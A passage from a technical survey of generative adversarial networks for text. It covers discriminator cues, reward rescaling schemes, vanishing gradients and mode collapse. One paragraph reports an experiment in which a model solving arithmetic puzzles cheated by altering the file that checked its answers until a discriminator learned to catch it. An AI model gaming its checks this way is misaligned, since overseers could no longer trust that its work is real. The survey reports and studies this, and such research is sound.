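| Temperature | Dubois and colleagues | 95% (above 1) | 52% (below 1) |
| Generator | Dugan and colleagues | 96% (GPT-2) | 34% (GPT-4) |
| Domain | Dugan and colleagues | 99.9% (news) | 0.4% (movie reviews) |
| Source of human news | Dubois and colleagues | at least 95% (original) | 72% (new) |

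Each row gives the results for one detector. Dugan and colleagues' figures are the share of generated texts the detector catches when it wrongly flags 5% of human texts across the benchmark. The other figures are accuracies.

The 44% accuracy in the table is worse than guessing, although the generated text in training and testing came from the same GPT-2 model. The classifier was trained on top-k text, which overuses common words, so the rarer words in untruncated samples probably made them look human. In a mixed set of human and untruncated texts, half were generated, but the classifier gave them an average probability of 14.5% of being generated.

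Training on several kinds of generated text helps. When Dubois and colleagues trained a classifier on a mixture of all their settings, it reached at least 95% accuracy on each. But when they replaced the BBC articles among the human test texts with news from other sites, average accuracy fell to 72%. They concluded that the classifier had mostly overfitted to its human training texts. A GAN discriminator could overfit in the same way, because its set of real texts is also fixed.

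*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), the source of the high error rates on non-native speakers' essays described earlier, found that the same seven detectors were almost perfect on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Of the 91 non-native essays, 18 were wrongly flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. The two sets came from different sources, so the writers' first language may not be the only reason for the gap. Within the non-native set, however, the 18 essays flagged by all seven had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. The detectors apparently treated predictable wording as a sign of machine authorship, when here it more likely reflected a limited command of English.

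### What the generator learns from a shallow cue

If the reward depends on a cue, the generator can increase its reward by changing the cue without improving the text. The detector Binoculars is an extreme example. It compares how surprising a text is with the level of surprise predicted by a related language model, and classifies unusually predictable text as generated. Dubois and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99 for Llama's output at temperature 0.5 and 0.002 at temperature 1.3, where the detector ranked almost every generated text as more human than the human ones. The output at temperature 1.3 was nonsense, with a perplexity of about 14,000 compared with 14 for human text. A generator trained on this score as a fixed reward could get a higher reward for gibberish than for good writing. A co-trained discriminator would soon encounter the gibberish in training and learn to reject it,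 so this failure should not last long in a GAN.

Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether generators that fool classifiers also fool people. They collected product reviews from twelve generators, including SeqGAN and two of its successors, and trained seven classifiers to distinguish them from real Amazon reviews. They also had 900 people judge 3,600 reviews, half of them real. No classifier's ranking of the generators correlated positively with the human ranking. The GANs were among the best at fooling classifiers, but people tended to recognise their reviews as machine-generated easily.

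Variety explained much of the disagreement between classifiers and people. The generators with the least varied output were the easiest for classifiers to recognise and the hardest for people, who judged each review on its own and looked for bad grammar, wrong words and contradictions. The study doesn't show that adversarial training caused this pattern, since an ordinary LSTM sampled at temperature 1 fooled the classifiers about as well as the GANs did.

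Damani and colleagues tested this more directly in one experiment by training a language model to repair faulty programs, with a discriminator's score as its only reward. The discriminator compared the model's repairs with human ones. The model learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but its reprairs were not correct any more often than before. The size of an edit is easy to see in the examples, but judging correctness requires working out what the program does.

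### Whether removing cues improves the text

The counter-argument is that a discriminator which keeps learning will not stop at the first cue. Once the generator has corrected its sentence lengths, the discriminator has to find another difference, until only those that are harder to detect remain, such as contradictions and weak plots. In Goodfellow and colleagues' theory, this process ends only when the generator matches the distribution of real text exactly. Many surface cues are also real faults. A generator that keeps writing the same review has failed to learn that distribution, even if each copy would pass as human.

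In Ippolito and colleagues' experiment, BERT was 81% accurate at telling nucleus samples from human text, while a classifier using only word counts was 60% accurate, so much of what BERT used must lie in how words fit together. They took this as a sign that the task needs more complex understanding, but they also cite doubts about whether BERT understands text or exploits subtler, accidental statistical patterns.

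Damani and colleagues found that a co-trained discriminator could correct a fault that emerged during training. Their model solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by altering the file that checked its answers. Cheating rose around step 30, then fell to nearly zero, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. The share of puzzles solved without cheating rose from 20% to 60%. But the model was also rewarded for passing the check. With the discriminator's reward alone, it rarely cheated but didn't become meaningfully better at the puzzles. In story writing, the discriminator's reward alone raised the win rate against human stories only marginally.

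Scialom and colleagues report that, after they changed how the generator samples during training, their GAN improved on likelihood training in text generation, question generation and summarisation. For unprompted text generation, they measured quality by word overlap with real text, a surface feature.

Their experiments also suggest why the process might not eliminate the cues one by one. When the samples came from the same generator one epoch earlier, the average probability of being human rose from 0.23 to 0.31 at temperature 1, and from 0.17 to 0.26 at temperature 0. Each discriminator was somewhat worse at recognising the generator's older patterns, so a generator could return to them and earn reward again. Scialom and colleagues connect this to GANs in which the two networks cycle instead of converging. Chen and colleagues found that repeated rounds in SeqGAN and RelGAN did not bring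 generated text closer to real text, which also counts against steady improvement.

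## How confident discriminators remove the learning signal, and how rewards are rescaled

A discriminator that relies on shallow cues rewards the wrong changes, while a very confident one can give nearly the same score to everything the generator writes. Papers on language GANs usually call this second failure the vanishing gradient problem, a name that comes from image GANs. An image generator stops learning when small changes to its images barely affect the discriminator's score. A generator trained by policy gradient stops learning for a different reason, which is that all its samples get nearly the same score, so a remedy for one problem may not solve the other.

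### Gradients through a saturated discriminator

If the generator's output is continuous, as with images or soft word vectors, its gradient passes through the discriminator. The discriminator's last step turns an unbounded number $a$, the logit, into a probability, $D = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The generator can minimise $\log(1-D)$, the saturating loss of the original minimax game, or $-\log D$, the non-saturating loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended instead. Their derivatives are

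$$\frac{d}{da}\log(1-D) = -D, \qquad \frac{d}{da}(-\log D) = -(1-D)$$

For a generated image with $D = 0.001$, the saturating loss multiplies the gradient by 0.001, and the non-saturating loss multiplies it by 0.999.

Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, under the saturating loss, the generator's gradient vanishes as the discriminator approaches a perfect one. If the discriminator's values and slopes are within $\epsilon$ of a perfect discriminator's, this gradient is smaller than $M\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, where $M$ limits how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. In their DCGAN experiment, the gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude in the best case after 4,000 discriminator updates.

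With the non-saturating loss, the gradients instead grew and became noisier as the discriminator improved, except when the DCGAN had already converged, and updates based on them made the images worse. The gradient of $-\log D$ is $-\nabla D / D$, and near a perfect discriminator both $\nabla D$ and $D$ are close to zero on generated images. If their remaining values are independent Gaussian noise, the ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance. Arjovsky and Bottou concede that independence is too strong an assumption, but the measured gradients behaved much as this model predicts.

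A policy gradient does not differentiate the discriminator, so a flat slope is not a problem in itself. SeqGAN could learn from a discriminator that was a step function, as long as its sampled sentences received different scores.

### Rewards that barely differ

Take the REINFORCE gradient from the first section and subtract the average reward as a baseline:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x) - \mathbb{E}[R])\, \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{gen}}(x)\big]$$

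By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of this gradient is at most

$$\mathrm{Std}(R)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{gen}}(x)\|^2}$$

The second factor depends only on the generator, so the discriminator affects the limit through the standard deviation of the rewards. If every sentence gets the same reward, the gradient is zero, whether that reward is 0.001 or 0.999. If $D$ never exceeds $\epsilon$ on generated text, the standard deviation cannot exceed $\epsilon/2$.

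Suppose a generator writes four sentences, and the discriminator scores them 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004. The best score is eight times the worst, but subtracting the average of 0.001875 gives the best sentence a weight of only 0.0021. If the scores had been 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the update would be 100 times as large.

Raising the learning rate would have the same effect on this one batch, but the scale of the scores changes as both networks train. A rate that suits scores near 0.001 would be far too high for a score of 0.5. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, can compensate for gradual changes in scale but not sudden ones.

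An accurate discriminator can still give the generator almost no learning signal. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with two discriminators that rank five sentences identically, from "I have a pen which writes well" down to scrambled words. The first scores them 1.0, 0.99999, $10^{-10}$, $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-20}$, and the second scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Both have the same AUROC, but Lu and colleagues say the second leads to much faster and more stable learning. A generator that produces only the three worst sentences gets practically no signal from the first discriminator.

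The effect also occurs in large language models. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the reward has a small standard deviation across the model's answers, even if the average reward is far from optimal. In their experiments this was common and made learning extremely slow. The most promising remedy was a short phase of supervised training beforehand, which could work with as few as 1% of the prompts. This fits SeqGAN's poor results after too little pretraining.

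*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences. It proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning extremely slow if its scores vary too little, so a less accurate one with more varied scores can do better. The same reward model may also give clearly different scores to one language model's answers but nearly equal scores to another's.

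### Six rewards for the same batch

Several language GANs kept the policy gradient and changed the reward. *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks* (Che, Li and colleagues, 2017) proposed MaliGAN, which replaces $D$ with the odds $D/(1-D)$ divided by their total over the batch. The odds of the four sentences total about 0.0075, so their shares are 6.7%, 13.3%, 26.6% and 53.4%.

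MaliGAN then subtracts a baseline $b$ that rises slowly from 0 to 1. Che and colleagues state that the weights sum to zero at $b = 1$. This is true if the odds are divided by their batch average, as in the table below. If they are divided by their batch total instead, the weights sum to zero at $b = 1/m$ in a batch of $m$ sentences, and at $b = 1$ all four weights would be negative.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses the log-odds, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, as the reward. At these low scores, each doubling of $D$ adds about 0.69 to the reward, so the four sentences receive evenly spaced rewards.

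The system of Guo and colleagues, LeakGAN, uses only the order of the scores. The sentence in position $\mathrm{rank}(i)$, counted from the best in a batch of $B$, earns

$$R_i = \sigma\!\left(\delta\left(0.5 - \frac{\mathrm{rank}(i)}{B}\right)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\delta = 12$. The four rewards are 0.002, 0.047, 0.5 and 0.953, from worst to best.

RankGAN, by Lin, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation*, has no $D$ at all. Its discriminator, called a ranker, turns each sentence into a vector and measures the cosine similarity $\alpha$ between that vector and the vector of a human-written reference. In their synthetic-data experiment, each generated sentence $s$ competed with one human sentence $h$, and its reward was

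$$R(s) = \frac{e^{\gamma\alpha(s)}}{e^{\gamma\alpha(s)} + e^{\gamma\alpha(h)}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how sharply the ranker separates them. The four $D$ scores cannot be converted into this reward. For illustration, the table assumes similarities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for the generated sentences, 0.6 for the human one, and $\gamma = 5$.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train language models on mathematics. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A generator without a prompt can treat the whole batch as one group.

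The table shows the weight of each sentence's $\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ in the batch average, with the mean weight subtracted in every row.

| Reward | $D=0.0005$ | $D=0.001$ | $D=0.002$ | $D=0.004$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw $D$ | −0.0014 | −0.0009 | +0.0001 | +0.0021 |
| MaliGAN | −0.73 | −0.47 | +0.07 | +1.14 |
| Log-odds | −1.04 | −0.35 | +0.35 | +1.04 |
| RankGAN (assumed similarities) | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.11 |
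| LeakGAN | −0.37 | −0.33 | +0.12 | +0.58 |
| GRPO, applied to $D$ | −1.03 | −0.65 | +0.09 | +1.59 |

LeakGAN, the log-odds, MaliGAN and GRPO give the best sentence a weight about 270 to 750 times larger than raw $D$ does. MaliGAN and GRPO keep the weights in almost the same proportions as raw $D$, because $D/(1-D)$ nearly equals $D$ when $D$ is small. The log-odds give the second-best sentence much more credit.

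### What an optimal discriminator would make them optimise

For any fixed reward, the policy gradient equals $\sum_x R(x)\,\nabla_\theta p_{\text{gen}}(x)$. An optimal discriminator satisfies $D^*/(1-D^*) = p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{gen}}$. Substituting this into the sum shows which divergence each reward reduces, at least for the current update. With MaliGAN's odds,

$$\sum_x \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}\,\nabla_\theta p_{\text{gen}}(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{gen}}(x)$$

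The right-hand side is the gradient of likelihood training. Che and colleagues prove this for sentences sampled from a slightly older copy of the generator. An optimal discriminator would therefore make MaliGAN an indirect form of likelihood training, which reweights generated sentences to estimate a gradient that could be computed directly from real ones.

MaliGAN trains the generator through a discriminator instead of directly on real sentences, which should have two advantages. The generator learns from its own sentences, which should reduce exposure bias. It should also overfit less, because the discriminator could learn to reject sentences that reproduce noise in the training data, though not if it has memorised the training sentences. MaliGAN also gives the generator a more stable target. When the reward is $\log D$ plus a bonus for variety, the target distribution changes whenever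 the discriminator does, but MaliGAN's target stays close to the real distribution as long as the discriminator is well trained.

With the log-odds as the reward, the sum becomes $\sum_x \nabla_\theta p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$, which is the negative gradient of the reverse KL. This objective penalizes the generator only slightly for leaving out part of the real text.

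In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the log-odds follow from the discriminator's structure. The 2025 survey of reward models by Yu and colleagues gives it as

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy's known probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the network learns only $f$. The log-odds are then $f - \log\pi$. Averaged over the policy's own actions, $-\log \pi$ is its entropy, so the generator earns reward for variety as well as for a high $f$. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that training this discriminator with the ordinary GAN loss gives the same gradient as inverse reinforcement learning, with $f$ as the reward function, provided that the policy is already optimal for $f$. The structure suits language models because they can compute $\pi$ exactly for every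 token.

Using raw $D$ as the reward also gives a sensible objective in theory. Let $M$ be the even mixture of real and generated text. The gradient of $-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, M)$ is $\sum_x D^*(x)\,\nabla_\theta p_{\text{gen}}(x)$, so SeqGAN's reward reduces one of the two KL terms whose average is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. However, the update is tiny when the discriminator is dominant. In a large batch, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the update but not its direction, so it would reduce the same KL divergence.

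The reward $\log D$ gives the reverse KL minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Arjovsky and Bottou point out that the second term has the wrong sign, so it pushes the two distributions apart. This term has little effect under a dominant discriminator, because $\log D$ and the log-odds are almost equal when $D$ is close to zero.

LeakGAN's rank-based rewards do not correspond to a fixed divergence. Their mean and variance are the same in every batch, which Guo and colleagues consider an advantage because it keeps the updates stable. But it also means the average reward cannot rise as the generator improves. Even if the generator matched real text exactly, so that every sentence should score 1/2, breaking the ties would still produce rewards of the usual size.

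Lin and colleagues describe an equilibrium for RankGAN in which the generator reproduces the human distribution, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that training reaches it. The ranker is trained to maximize the average log-reward of human sentences minus that of generated ones, which simplifies to $\gamma\,(\alpha(h) - \alpha(s))$ in a one-to-one comparison. The ranker therefore widens the gap in average similarity, which makes it closer to a critic (a discriminator with no probability output) than to a classifier.

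### When the discriminator is wrong

With an optimal discriminator, the average of $D/(1-D)$ over generated text is exactly 1. In the batch of four, it is 0.0019. The discriminator may be overconfident, or almost all the weight may belong to sentences that the generator hardly ever writes. In either case, MaliGAN's normalisation multiplies the odds by about 530, as if these four sentences represented all real text.

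Che and colleagues argue that this reduces the variance, because the odds become very large where $D$ is near 1 and the generator rarely produces such sentences. But those sentences include the real text that the generator is missing. Forward KL penalises their absence heavily, while an estimate from a small batch usually leaves them out. If one does appear, it receives almost all the weight. For example, a fifth sentence with $D = 0.9$ would have odds of 9 and receive 99.9% of the total weight.

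MaliGAN's update is also guaranteed to reduce the forward KL with an imperfect discriminator, if the batch is large enough and every score lies between 0.5 and its optimal value. The guarantee covers discriminators that are too cautious, but not overconfident ones.

Log-odds rewards have no upper or lower limit. Raising $D$ from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-10}$ increases the reward by 23, as much as raising it from 0.00001 to 0.99999. The reward can therefore differ as much between two kinds of gibberish as between a sentence that is almost certainly generated and one that is almost certainly real. Clipping the log-odds prevents this, but it again gives the same reward to all sentences whose log-odds are below the lower limit.

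GRPO and LeakGAN can amplify noise because they always produce strong preferences, even when the discriminator's scores barely differ. Suppose the four scores were 0.00100, 0.00101, 0.00102 and 0.00103, a spread that could easily be accidental. GRPO would give weights from −1.34 to +1.34, and LeakGAN would give the same weights as before. MaliGAN and the log-odds depend on ratios between scores, so their weights would range only from about −0.015 to +0.015.

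RankGAN's reward can also vanish if the scale $\gamma$ is too large. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so in a one-to-one comparison the reward cannot fall below $1/(1+e^{2\gamma})$. This minimum is 0.12 for $\gamma = 1$ but only about two billionths for $\gamma = 10$. Making $\gamma$ very small does not solve the problem, because all sentences then get almost the same reward, as Lin and colleagues note.

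### Rewards for individual words

A single score for a whole sentence also doesn't show which words deserve credit. To address this, MaliGAN, RankGAN and LeakGAN all used rollouts like SeqGAN's, which reward each token with the average score of several completed sentences. That average can't lie outside the range of the completions' scores, so if none scores above 0.004, no token's reward can exceed 0.004. Because rollouts assign credit more precisely but don't strengthen the signal, these systems combined them with a new reward.

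The full version of MaliGAN keeps the first $N$ words of a real sentence, has the generator complete it several times, and normalises the odds among those completions only. $N$ shrinks towards zero as training goes on. Normalising this way lets every real sentence contribute a useful signal, whereas one sentence with very high odds can take nearly all the weight when the whole batch is normalised together. GRPO likewise compares only answers to the same prompt.

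A discriminator can also score individual steps. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning does this because, according to the survey, scoring whole sequences of actions gives too much variance. ScratchGAN, the system in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, rewards each token with a bounded score.

LeakGAN's discriminator turns a text into a vector of features (1,720 numbers in the synthetic-data experiments) and computes the score $D$ from them. The generator receives this score and, at every step, the features of the words written so far. The generator's manager, an LSTM, turns these features into a goal, which is a direction in the feature space. Its worker, another LSTM, combines the last four goals with the words so far to choose the next word.

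The discriminator's reward trains the manager to set goals that match the feature changes found in high-scoring sentences. The worker's own reward is the average cosine similarity between recent feature changes and the manager's goals:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\big(f_t - f_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big)$$

where $f_t$ are the features, $g_t$ the goals and $c = 4$. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so this reward doesn't shrink when $D$ approaches zero. The worker still depends on the discriminator to define useful features, however, and the generator cannot write at all without running the discriminator's feature extractor.

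### Reported results

On SeqGAN's synthetic data, each new system reported a lower oracle NLL than the last. These are Guo and colleagues' figures:

| Method | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 9.04 | 10.41 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 | 10.31 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 | 9.96 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| Oracle's own sequences | 5.75 | 4.07 |

This measure ignores variety, and the table compares whole systems. LeakGAN was already ahead after pretraining, before any adversarial reward could have helped, and it also alternated adversarial training with likelihood training.

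RankGAN's advantage didn't carry over to every dataset. In Lin and colleagues' own test, 28 people rated captions on a scale from 1 to 10 and gave RankGAN an average of 4.61, SeqGAN 3.44 and human writers 6.42. On news sentences, however, Guo and colleagues measured a BLEU-2 score of 0.778 for RankGAN and 0.859 for SeqGAN. (BLEU-2 measures how many single words and word pairs a text shares with real text.)

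Che and colleagues tested MaliGAN on held-out sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Perplexity fell from 138.2 with likelihood training to 125.3 with basic MaliGAN and 123.8 with the full version. Unlike the oracle NLL, perplexity rises when the generator gives real text little probability. The comparison didn't include a version trained on raw $D$, so it doesn't show how much the new reward contributed. They did make that comparison on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, where raw $D$ gave clearly worse samples.

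Guan, Li and colleagues (2018) tested this more directly on text in *Generation of Synthetic Electronic Medical Record Text*. They trained generators on Chinese hospital records using different rewards and discriminators. NLL here is the negative log-likelihood of real held-out records under the generator, so lower values mean a better fit.

| Training | Discriminator | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | None | 6.21 |
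| LeakGAN's ranks | Recurrent | 6.12 |
| Raw $D$ (SeqGAN) | SeqGAN's | 5.97 |
| $D/(1-D)$ | Recurrent | 5.96 |
| $D/(1-D)$ | Convolutional | 5.78 |

With the same recurrent discriminator, the odds, $D/(1-D)$, worked better as a reward than ranks. Switching to a convolutional discriminator improved results slightly more than switching from ranks to odds. The simplest discriminator, a linear model based on averaged word vectors, gave such poor rewards that training failed. The dataset had only 2,216 records, and Guan and colleagues added a step of likelihood training after every adversarial step. Test NLL also favours the odds, since that reward corresponds to the forward KL.

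### Why a larger reward may not be a better one

The odds, log-odds, ranks and group-normalised scores all keep sentences in the order the discriminator gave them, so the sentence with the highest $D$ always gets the largest weight. If that order is wrong, rescaling makes the generator learn the discriminator's mistakes faster.

The training loss does little to make a dominant discriminator rank generated sentences correctly. Its loss on the four examples is $-\sum_i \log(1-D_i)$, or about 0.0075. Swapping the scores of the best and worst sentences leaves this total unchanged, because all four have the same label, "generated". Any useful ranking must therefore come from what the network has learned by comparing them with real text. If it has learned something general about good writing, it may still rank a nearly correct sentence above a garbled one when both score close to zero, but it may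 not if it has memorised its training sentences.

The discriminator may also be ranking sentences by a shallow feature, such as length. If the sentence with $D = 0.004$ scores highest only because its length is typical of real text, raw $D$ gives it a weight of 0.0021 and the generator hardly changes. GRPO raises the weight to 1.59, so the generator quickly learns to write sentences of that length.

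## Why generators turn to short, repetitive and generic text

Rescaling the rewards makes a generator shift faster toward text that the discriminator scores highly. If the discriminator stops learning and the generator continues far enough in this direction, it will produce only a single sentence, even when every score is correct.

### Collapse against a fixed discriminator

Suppose real text contains only three sentences, and the generator writes A slightly too rarely and B slightly too often.

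| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in real text | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability under the generator | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ideal score $D^*$ | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| $D^*$ if the generator writes only A | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

With the scores in the third row, the generator's average reward is 0.494. Matching real text exactly would raise it to 0.506, but writing only A would raise it to 0.556, so the generator's best response to this discriminator is to collapse completely onto A.

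A small step towards A makes A more common and B less common, which brings the generator closer to real text. Once A has passed 50%, further steps move the generator away from real text. An updated discriminator would by then score A below 0.5, but a fixed one would still give it 0.56.

A generator can fall into a single pattern when its reward never changes. PG-BLEU trains the generator by policy gradient, as SeqGAN does, but the reward is BLEU, which measures overlap with real text, and no discriminator adapts to the output. When Lu and colleagues tried it, all the generated text followed one pattern, and they left the method out of their results.

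### Why lost sentences rarely return

Once the generator writes only A, a retrained discriminator gives A a score of 0.33 and the other two sentences, B and C, a score of 1. The generator could triple its reward by writing B or C, but policy-gradient updates use only sentences the generator samples.

Suppose a generator produces only three sentences, with a probability of 99.8% for A and 0.1% each for B and C. In 88% of batches of 64, every sentence is A and earns the same reward. If the baseline is the batch average, subtracting it leaves zero and the generator doesn't change. Without a baseline, as in SeqGAN, the positive reward makes A even more probable. Lu and colleagues likewise blame mode collapse on REINFORCE, because it keeps raising the probability of tokens that have already scored well.

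Caccia and colleagues measured a sharp drop in the generator's entropy as soon as adversarial training began. Their best GANs had the lowest learning rates and a lot of pretraining, so they probably stayed close to the likelihood-trained models they started from.

If B does turn up in a batch, its high reward may lead the generator to produce B instead. The ideal scores then become 0.23 for B and 1 for A and C, so A again earns a higher reward than B. Alternating updates can keep the two networks in this cycle. The generator would produce every sentence at some point in training, but only one at a time. Scialom and colleagues found that discriminators became worse at recognising a generator's older samples, which fits this account but does not directly show such a cycle.

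### How much the divergence matters

Explanations of mode collapse often blame reverse KL, which penalises omissions much less than forward KL does. If a generator keeps only a share $m$ of real text, in the right proportions, and drops the rest, its reverse KL is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) = \log\frac{1}{m}$$

The penalty is 0.22 for dropping C and 0.69 for dropping both B and C. These penalties are small, but omissions still don't benefit a generator with enough capacity to match real text.

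With an ideal, up-to-date discriminator, SeqGAN's raw reward $D$ reduces the divergence from real text to the even mixture, rather than reverse KL. This divergence is only 0.14 for a generator that writes nothing but A, so the penalty for collapse is even smaller than under reverse KL. The outdated scores and missing samples described above can overcome this weak protection and cause collapse.

### Why the surviving text has its particular form

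Longer texts are easier to detect, so a generator can raise its reward by ending its sentences sooner. If each word has an independent 5% chance of revealing that the text is generated, a five-word sentence escapes detection 77% of the time, a 20-word sentence 36% and a 40-word sentence 13%. Lu and colleagues report that SeqGAN tends to write short sequences because it can more easily learn to write them well enough to score highly.

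Short output is a common form of collapse but not a universal one, because a discriminator can also learn how long real texts are and penalise short ones. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity-Promoting GAN*, compared a version of SeqGAN with a likelihood-trained model on three datasets. SeqGAN produced 7% fewer words on Yelp reviews, but 23% more on Amazon reviews and 3% more in dialogue. Kannan and Vinyals's dialogue discriminator favoured longer replies.

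A generator can keep repeating itself because the discriminator scores one text at a time. The discriminator cannot detect from a single caption that the generator has written the same one 50 times. It can learn this only after the repeated caption has become common among the generated examples in its training data.

Repetition within a text should be easier to detect, but the discriminator's architecture can make it miss repeated phrases. In the convolutional discriminator that Guan and colleagues used for medical records, each filter detects a short word pattern and passes on only its strongest response in the text. A realistic phrase therefore produces much the same output whether it occurs once or three times, except in filters that also cover the words around it. Rollouts can also encourage repetition. If "in front of a" usually leads to high-scoring completions, the generator receives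 high rewards for those words wherever they appear and learns to use them more often.

Generic replies are a safe choice in dialogue, where the discriminator judges whether a reply fits the preceding lines. Suppose "I don't know" scores 0.4 after any prompt, while a specific reply scores 0.8 if it fits and 0.05 if it doesn't. A generator that finds a fitting reply only 30% of the time averages 0.275 with specific replies, so it does better with "I don't know". This advantage also depends on the discriminator being out of date. If the phrase makes up 2% of real replies but 30% of generated ones, its ideal score across all prompts is about 0.06.

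Likelihood training can produce generic text too. Xu and colleagues found that "the" made up 4.2% of the words in real reviews and 7.1% in those from their likelihood-trained model, while "was" rose from 1.5% to 5.3%. They attribute this overuse of common words to the likelihood objective. But a model that fits the data well and samples from its full distribution should reproduce the real frequencies, so the cause may instead be poor fit or the way words were chosen from its predictions.

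### Documented outputs

Caccia and colleagues remark in a footnote that most official implementations of language GANs were prone to "extreme mode collapse", which made published results hard to reproduce. They don't list the implementations or give a measurement for each.

A likelihood-trained model collapses completely when it always picks the most probable word. In Caccia and colleagues' example, both news samples are the same sentence, in which a company's shares "rose 1.5 percent to 1.81 percent". The sentence is fluent, and a reader who saw only one copy could not tell that the model had repeated it.

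Published GAN samples are usually less extreme. A LeakGAN caption reprinted by Caccia and colleagues reads "A bathroom with a toilet and sink and mirror". In *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018) ran LeakGAN themselves and printed "A bathroom with a toilet, window, and white sink". The resemblance suggests that LeakGAN often reuses a template, but bathrooms are also a common subject in COCO captions. SeqGAN's news samples are varied, but many make no sense. One begins "We had to take it a good day for a military".

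The table gives Lu and colleagues' Self-BLEU scores for sequences of up to five words, where higher values mean more repetition. The figures for real text come from Caccia and colleagues.

| Source | COCO captions | EMNLP news |
|---|---|---|
| Real training text | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Likelihood training | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| MaskGAN | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| MaliGAN | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| SeqGAN | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| RankGAN | 0.62 | 0.30 |
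| LeakGAN | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| TextGAN | 0.75 | 0.96 |

TextGAN, which trains the generator to match features of real text, collapsed almost completely on news. LeakGAN's output was clearly repetitive, while SeqGAN's was only slightly more repetitive than real news. MaskGAN, whose generator learns by filling in blanks, had the most varied output. But its BLEU-2 score against real news was 0.265, compared with 0.724 for SeqGAN, which means that much of MaskGAN's text did not resemble news at all.

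Guan and colleagues warn that generators of medical records tend to produce "short repeated parts" to earn high scores. Their published figures don't show this. Self-BLEU was 0.927 for both SeqGAN and likelihood training, and between 0.916 and 0.921 for their own systems. The figures for their own systems, however, come from adversarial training with added likelihood updates, which they say reduced collapse in practice.

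In dialogue, SeqGAN was about as repetitive as the likelihood-trained model, so adversarial training did not cause most of the repetition, but it did little to reduce it. Xu and colleagues trained both models on film and television subtitles and counted about 4,500 distinct replies from SeqGAN and 4,100 from the likelihood-trained model. If these counts cover all 12,000 test prompts, only 38% and 34% of the replies were distinct.

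### Entropy bonuses

A direct remedy is to reward the generator for variety. It then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[R(x)] + \lambda H(p_{\text{gen}}), \qquad H(p_{\text{gen}}) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[\log p_{\text{gen}}(x)]$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. For a fixed reward, the best generator is no longer a single sentence but

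$$p_{\text{gen}}(x) = \frac{e^{R(x)/\lambda}}{\sum_{x'} e^{R(x')/\lambda}}$$

With the original $D^*$ scores from the three-sentence example and $\lambda = 0.1$, the generator would write A 54% of the time, B 15% and C 31%. It still writes all three sentences, but it writes C twice as often as B, even though B is more common in real text.

The size of the bonus is hard to choose for real language. Since $D$ lies between 0 and 1, $\lambda = 1$ would make the best sentence at most $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable as the worst string of words. Nonsensical strings vastly outnumber good sentences, so almost all the output would be nonsense. A very small $\lambda$ avoids this but lets the generator come close to collapse.

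Caccia and colleagues searched 300 GAN configurations for each dataset, with an entropy bonus as one of the options. Likelihood training still gave a better combination of quality and variety, with a sixth as many trials. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus.

Guo and colleagues suggested raising the sampling temperature during training to make the output more varied. In a test of 30 GANs that differed only in training temperature, those trained at higher temperatures produced less varied text once the temperature returned to normal, because the generator had compensated by making its own probabilities more extreme.

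### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Shi and colleagues combined an entropy bonus with a different kind of reward. A neural network gives every word a reward, and the sum $R(x)$ defines a probability for the whole text:

$$p_\phi(x) = \frac{e^{R(x)}}{Z}$$

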